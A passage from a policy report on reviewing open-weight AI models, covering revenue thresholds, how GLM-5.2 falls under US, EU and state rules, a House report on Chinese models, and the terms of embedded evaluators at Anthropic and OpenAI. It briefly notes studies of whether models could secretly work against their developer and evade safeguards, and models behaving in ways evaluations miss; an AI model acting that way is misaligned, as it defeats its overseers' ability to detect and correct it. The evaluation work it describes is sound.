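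A revenue threshold protects universities and small companies from costs they might not be able to afford, such as an outside audit. But revenue is a particularly poor measure of the risk from open weights. The developer may earn nothing from the people who download its model, so a developer with modest sales could have millions of users.

The $500 million threshold can also treat similar models differently depending on who owns them. Alibaba is far above it because of its shopping and cloud businesses, while a specialist AI company with an equally capable model might be far below it. Compute would be a better way to decide which models need review. Developers that can't afford a full audit could receive public money or undergo a smaller set of tests.

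### GLM-5.2 under each rule

CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the Illinois revenue threshold. Yet the company was worth $65 billion on the stock market in July 2026, and CAISI considered its GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June.

| Rule or programme | Deciding test | Does it reach GLM-5.2? |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of August 2026 | Reportedly closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk | No, because its weights are public; the release also came seven weeks before the White House meeting |
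| CAISI's testing of released models | Availability of the model | Yes; CAISI downloaded and tested it after release |
| White House Accord | Whether the developer signed | No; Z.ai is not a signatory |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Yes, if Z.ai offers it there, with fewer duties if the licence qualifies as open source |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Uncertain without Z.ai's training compute |
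| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk and the developer's signature | Only if GLM-5.2 poses systemic risk and Z.ai signs |
| Illinois audit law | Revenue above $500 million | No, based on 2025 revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, main duties | Revenue above $500 million and more than 10^26 operations | No, based on 2025 revenue |

None of the US rules therefore required or offered an outside review of GLM-5.2 before anyone could download it. Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has a law that might have required Z.ai to evaluate the model, depending on how much compute was used to train it.

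Z.ai may soon exceed the revenue threshold. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach about $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. The Illinois test would then cover Z.ai, whose models would already have been among the most capable open releases for about two years. State officials would still have to enforce the law against a company based in Beijing.

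### The House report on Chinese models

Two committees of the US House of Representatives have proposed a different approach, based mainly on where a model comes from. In April 2026, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China began investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation started with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The committees later added the delivery company DoorDash and received classified briefings.

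Their report came out on 20 November. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, it found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on these. The committees also concluded that much of China's progress depends on copying abilities from American models, that Beijing wants to create global dependence, and that the models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

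Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and users of that coding model might not know that it began as a Chinese one.

The best available usage figures cover only part of the market. OpenRouter, a US service that passes requests to many different models, sent 60% of American tokens to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) explains why the committees think such data could greatly understate use. A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records. But OpenRouter's customers may be unusually interested in cheap models, in which case 60% would overstate the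 open-weight share among American companies that buy access through a service. The figure suggests that use is substantial, but it is weaker evidence of how large that use is.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek's technology from civilian federal agencies, and the committees want to extend such restrictions to other Chinese developers. They also recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit copying.

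The chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models will be harder to remove, because people can download, adapt and rename them without disclosing their origin. This is a fair point, but it also makes a ban harder to apply. An agency would have to decide whether a product built on a Chinese model counts as Chinese, and after enough further training, the agency might not be able to tell where the model came from.

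The committees' evidence on hacking is more concrete. They cite an American developer's report from September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that the US can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The claim matters mainly because anyone could now download a model with that level of ability. It doesn't show that the gap has suddenly closed, since a five-month lag is within UK AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months. The claim comes from a competitor, so it would be worth checking independently.

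The report also describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals can use open-weight models to cause harm, but not that Airbnb or a government agency would be unsafe using the same model. Banning the model from federal systems would not stop an attacker from downloading it.

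Uren calls the committees' account of the risks to American companies "a bit handwavy". He argues that any AI system could have hard-to-detect security problems, wherever its developer is based. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files cryptographically and uses several overlapping protections. These precautions don't depend on knowing whether a model has a hidden flaw, though they may not catch every subtle error or bias.

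Uren is more worried that American developers will lose the market to cheaper competitors, and he supports the proposal to build a domestic alternative. US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies buy access through a service. The report doesn't compare the cost of running open weights on a company's own hardware, so that figure is of little use for estimating what companies save by hosting models themselves.

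Before the House report came out, a Chinese spokesman called similar US claims of copying groundless and accused Washington of smearing China's AI industry, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Even if a hospital or government agency knew whether a developer had copied from an American model, it still wouldn't know whether the resulting model was safe to use.

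A ban based on origin is easier to justify for the most sensitive federal systems, where a hidden flaw could do serious harm and the government can afford alternatives. For most other users, the committees' concern that ordinary evaluations may miss problems supports better evaluations of all open-weight models. A rule based only on nationality would exclude a Chinese model that had passed every available test, and it would not require any testing of an American derivative whose safeguards had been removed.

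## Who should sit on evaluation panels

A developer that agrees to outside review of its AI models chooses its own reviewers and negotiates terms with each. No single panel reviews AI models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than before by bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal models, code or staff. The terms show whom developers choose, how much the evaluators can see and what they can tell the public.

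### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still negotiating for strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

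Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing the missing text.

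Anthropic is developing three tiers of external evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the third and highest tier also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, one of the gpt-oss reviewers, is in the first tier and is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

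OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz both quote the company's description of the work.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
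| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader second assessment, on monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
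| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had previously received. METR had less freedom in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked through OpenAI's service, and the company's legal and communications staff had to approve its account (METR, 2026).

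The evaluators' funding also differs. METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's backers as individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

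### How independent the evaluators are

Critics of OpenAI's programme say it falls well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the research team too.

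OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can ask OpenAI to formally confirm something they learned informally. Without that confirmation, Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if it can establish the point independently. This protects OpenAI from a report based on a misunderstood remark, but it also lets the company keep an accurate remark out of the report. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

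Employees also have to be willing to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Two of them believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, colleagues who saw the dismissals may be more cautious with evaluators.

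Commercial ties are a separate problem. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture's role is hard to reconcile with that rule, because Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR meets that standard more easily, although it depends on developers for access.

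One AI developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers about safety, that it had used outside evaluators but preferred not to name them. Nobody outside the company can therefore check whether those evaluators have conflicts of interest or the relevant skills.

The size of the teams also limits what they can conclude. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is right that a team of six can't cover everything, but it can still find a serious problem. If it finds none, that is weak evidence that none exists.

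### Open-weight models in these programmes

None of the announced assessments names an open-weight model. METR's team at Anthropic is studying the closed Claude models. OpenAI is giving Apollo and Transluce access to unreleased models and selected public ones, which could include gpt-oss, but they will investigate OpenAI's training, internal tests and internal use of models, not what strangers could do with a downloaded copy. The gpt-oss review is the only one in METR's list of updates up to early November 2026 that names an open-weight model.

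This is partly because embedding gives outsiders access to a model's internals, which open weights already provide. But an evaluator embedded at an open-weight developer would still learn things the weights don't reveal. One at Moonshot, for example, could examine what the company filtered from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Evaluators could also find out whether a developer had run hostile fine-tuning tests without publishing them, which RAND could not establish from the public documents it reviewed.

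### The expertise an open ecosystem needs

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says the industry needs much clearer standards for who is qualified to evaluate what. In Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, she notes that evaluators have far more tests for models than for harnesses (agent programs). A weaker model in a better harness can outperform a leading model, so someone who understands only the model may misjudge the product a company uses.

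Even writing the questions for a biology evaluation takes specialists. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in complex laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A panel of software engineers could run this test but would struggle to tell whether a model's unusual answer was wrong or just unfamiliar to them.

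Hosting platforms control which results the public sees. Hugging Face lets any user submit a test score for a model, as InfoQ (2026) reports, but the model's authors can hide results or close the submission. The platform keeps a record of every change, so its staff could help a panel find results that authors had hidden.

Language skills matter for a similar reason, since testers can only find failures in languages they know. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* describes a 2024 open letter that asked developers to protect good-faith testers from legal action. By then, independent researchers had found weaknesses in how models handle languages with little training text.

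The table below is an inference from gaps that evaluators have documented, and no review body has adopted it as a list of seats.

| Expertise | Documented gap | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Most model families in RAND's review met none of its standards | Worst-case tests of altered copies |
| Model serving | The same model can perform differently on different hosts, as Smyth and colleagues found | Checks that a host is running the model correctly |
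| Derivative tracking | Platforms struggle to identify harmful derivatives reliably, according to Casper and colleagues | A way to choose which versions to retest |
| Biology and cybersecurity | CAISI graded whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers were correct | Judgement of whether an answer would help an attacker |
| Languages other than English | Tests in English alone would have missed most of Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship | Tests written by fluent speakers |
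| Downstream deployment | Few evaluations cover harnesses, according to Solaiman | Tests of the whole system that a hospital or bank would use |
| Hosting platforms | Model authors can hide results on Hugging Face | Download data, upload histories and hidden scores |

A panel could cover this with fewer than seven people. An engineer at a hosting company might understand both model serving and derivatives, and a panel evaluating a small model trained only for French grammar is unlikely to need a virologist. But the people who test a model for dangerous skills need to work closely with someone who can fine-tune it, because otherwise they will measure only the released version.

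### The nearest proposals

No one appears to have published a specific plan for giving open-model developers, hosting platforms, independent practitioners or people from other countries seats on a body that reviews open-weight models. Several existing projects come close to parts of such a plan.

Anthropic is in talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work, which would make a hosting platform an evaluator. But Anthropic would choose the evaluator and decide its tier of access, and the models under review would presumably be closed. Hugging Face also belongs to EvalEval, the research coalition that found so many test results with missing settings. EleutherAI's *EvalEval Coallition* lists Hugging Face as a partner alongside the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models. The coalition's membership is the closest match to what an open-weight panel would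 need, but its aim is to improve evaluation methods, not to decide whether a model is ready for release.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a group of companies focused on open models. According to The Next Web, Nvidia has contributed software for testing and tracing AI agents, and Hugging Face has contributed a safer file format for weights. These contributions would help evaluators, but they don't establish a body to review models.

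The closest precedent for including panel members from other countries is NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes. In July 2026 it published its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to set objectives, choose tests and bring out a model's full ability. UK AISI says industry leaders and civil society groups joined the network's meeting in Seoul that month. However, governments decide which institutes take part, and the guidance gives the network no power over model releases.

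AVERI, an institute founded in January 2026, wants company audits to become routine. Miles Brundage, who formerly ran OpenAI's policy research team, leads it. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that AVERI's framework defines four levels of assurance and depends on deep access to non-public information. AVERI also supported the Illinois audit law, which from 1 January 2028 will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The audited company would choose its auditor. AVERI has relevant expertise for open models, since its director of standards, Patricia Paskov, led RAND's work on open-weight evaluation.

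The evaluation company Forum AI uses only named experts with established public reputations because it believes they have more to lose by giving in to pressure. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* also warns that seeking a perfectly balanced head count can distract from finding independent thinkers. Naming experts makes conflicts of interest easier to check. But requiring an established reputation would exclude many of the hobbyists and junior researchers who know most about altering models, including some who work under pseudonyms. For them, a published record of tests that others have repeated would be a better qualification than reputation.

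A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press proposed that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founders and providing the first capital. A common fund would weaken the financial link between each evaluator and the company it assesses. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, so the fund would need independent managers to stop developers from collectively favouring lenient evaluators. It would also need to support tests of models whose developers contribute nothing, which include many open-weight models.

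### Conflicts, confidentiality, speed and responsibility

A wider panel would bring in people with competing interests. An engineer from Alibaba might want a strict verdict on Moonshot's latest model, while a company that hosts the model might want a lenient one. If the panel publishes its questions and settings, a rival laboratory can use the published weights to repeat the test and show that a biased score is wrong. But repeating a test doesn't settle how much danger is acceptable, and a member's interests could still influence that judgement. Members with a stake in the result could therefore supply evidence and answer questions without voting on the conclusion.

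Confidentiality is a much weaker objection once the weights are public. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed preventing leaks from embedded teams by having employees watch them and by barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second measure would be especially disruptive in a field this small, where METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither precaution makes sense for a model that anyone can download. A panel would still need to protect private test questions, harmful answers and any copies it had fine-tuned to be dangerous. It could share those with only a few specialists and leave most of its work open to everyone.

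If the review takes place before release, the usual secrecy applies and a large panel will also find it difficult to work quickly. In the 11 days between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the date promised for its weights, a new panel might not have agreed who would test what. A standing list of evaluators, with contracts signed and hardware reserved in advance, would help. After the weights are published, members can work in parallel without waiting for the developer or one another. Speed still matters, because attackers get the weights on the same day.

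Publishing a model's weights does not solve the problem of diluted responsibility and may make it worse. The developer of a closed model at least remains responsible for the service, whereas a dozen organisations could each test an open model for something convenient and assume that another was checking for biological risks. The more members a panel has, the easier that assumption becomes. One remedy would be to make a named organisation responsible for each subject, set a date for its results and publish a list of tests that nobody has completed. A small group could then sign the overall conclusion, so that readers know who is accountable if it is wrong.

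### Who should have to prove what

Some opponents of mandatory review say it puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. A developer that needs a panel's approval has to show that its model is safe, whereas people who publish software or research don't usually have to prove that it is harmless. These opponents think anyone who wants to stop a release should first show that it would cause harm. Nvidia's call to base protections on demonstrated risk reflects similar reasoning.

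Critics of voluntary review think the burden already falls on the wrong party, because outsiders have to find evidence of danger while developers can release what they like. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, objects that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Others told CNBC that letting AI companies write the rules is like letting drug companies sell medicines without a regulator's clearance.

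The drug comparison is limited because regulators can define a medicine's dose and intended patients, while an open-weight model has no fixed use and its users can change it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the settings tested. No developer could prove that every future modified version of its model would be safe, so requiring such proof would amount to banning open weights.

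Outsiders should not carry the whole burden either, since they usually get the weights only when it is too late to stop the release. A fairer division would require the developer of a highly capable model to show what it tested, including how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning. Anyone who wanted to block the release would have to identify a specific danger that the model adds to existing ones. Developers of small models would have much less to show, and fine-tuning specialists on a wider panel could run tests that those developers could not afford on their own.
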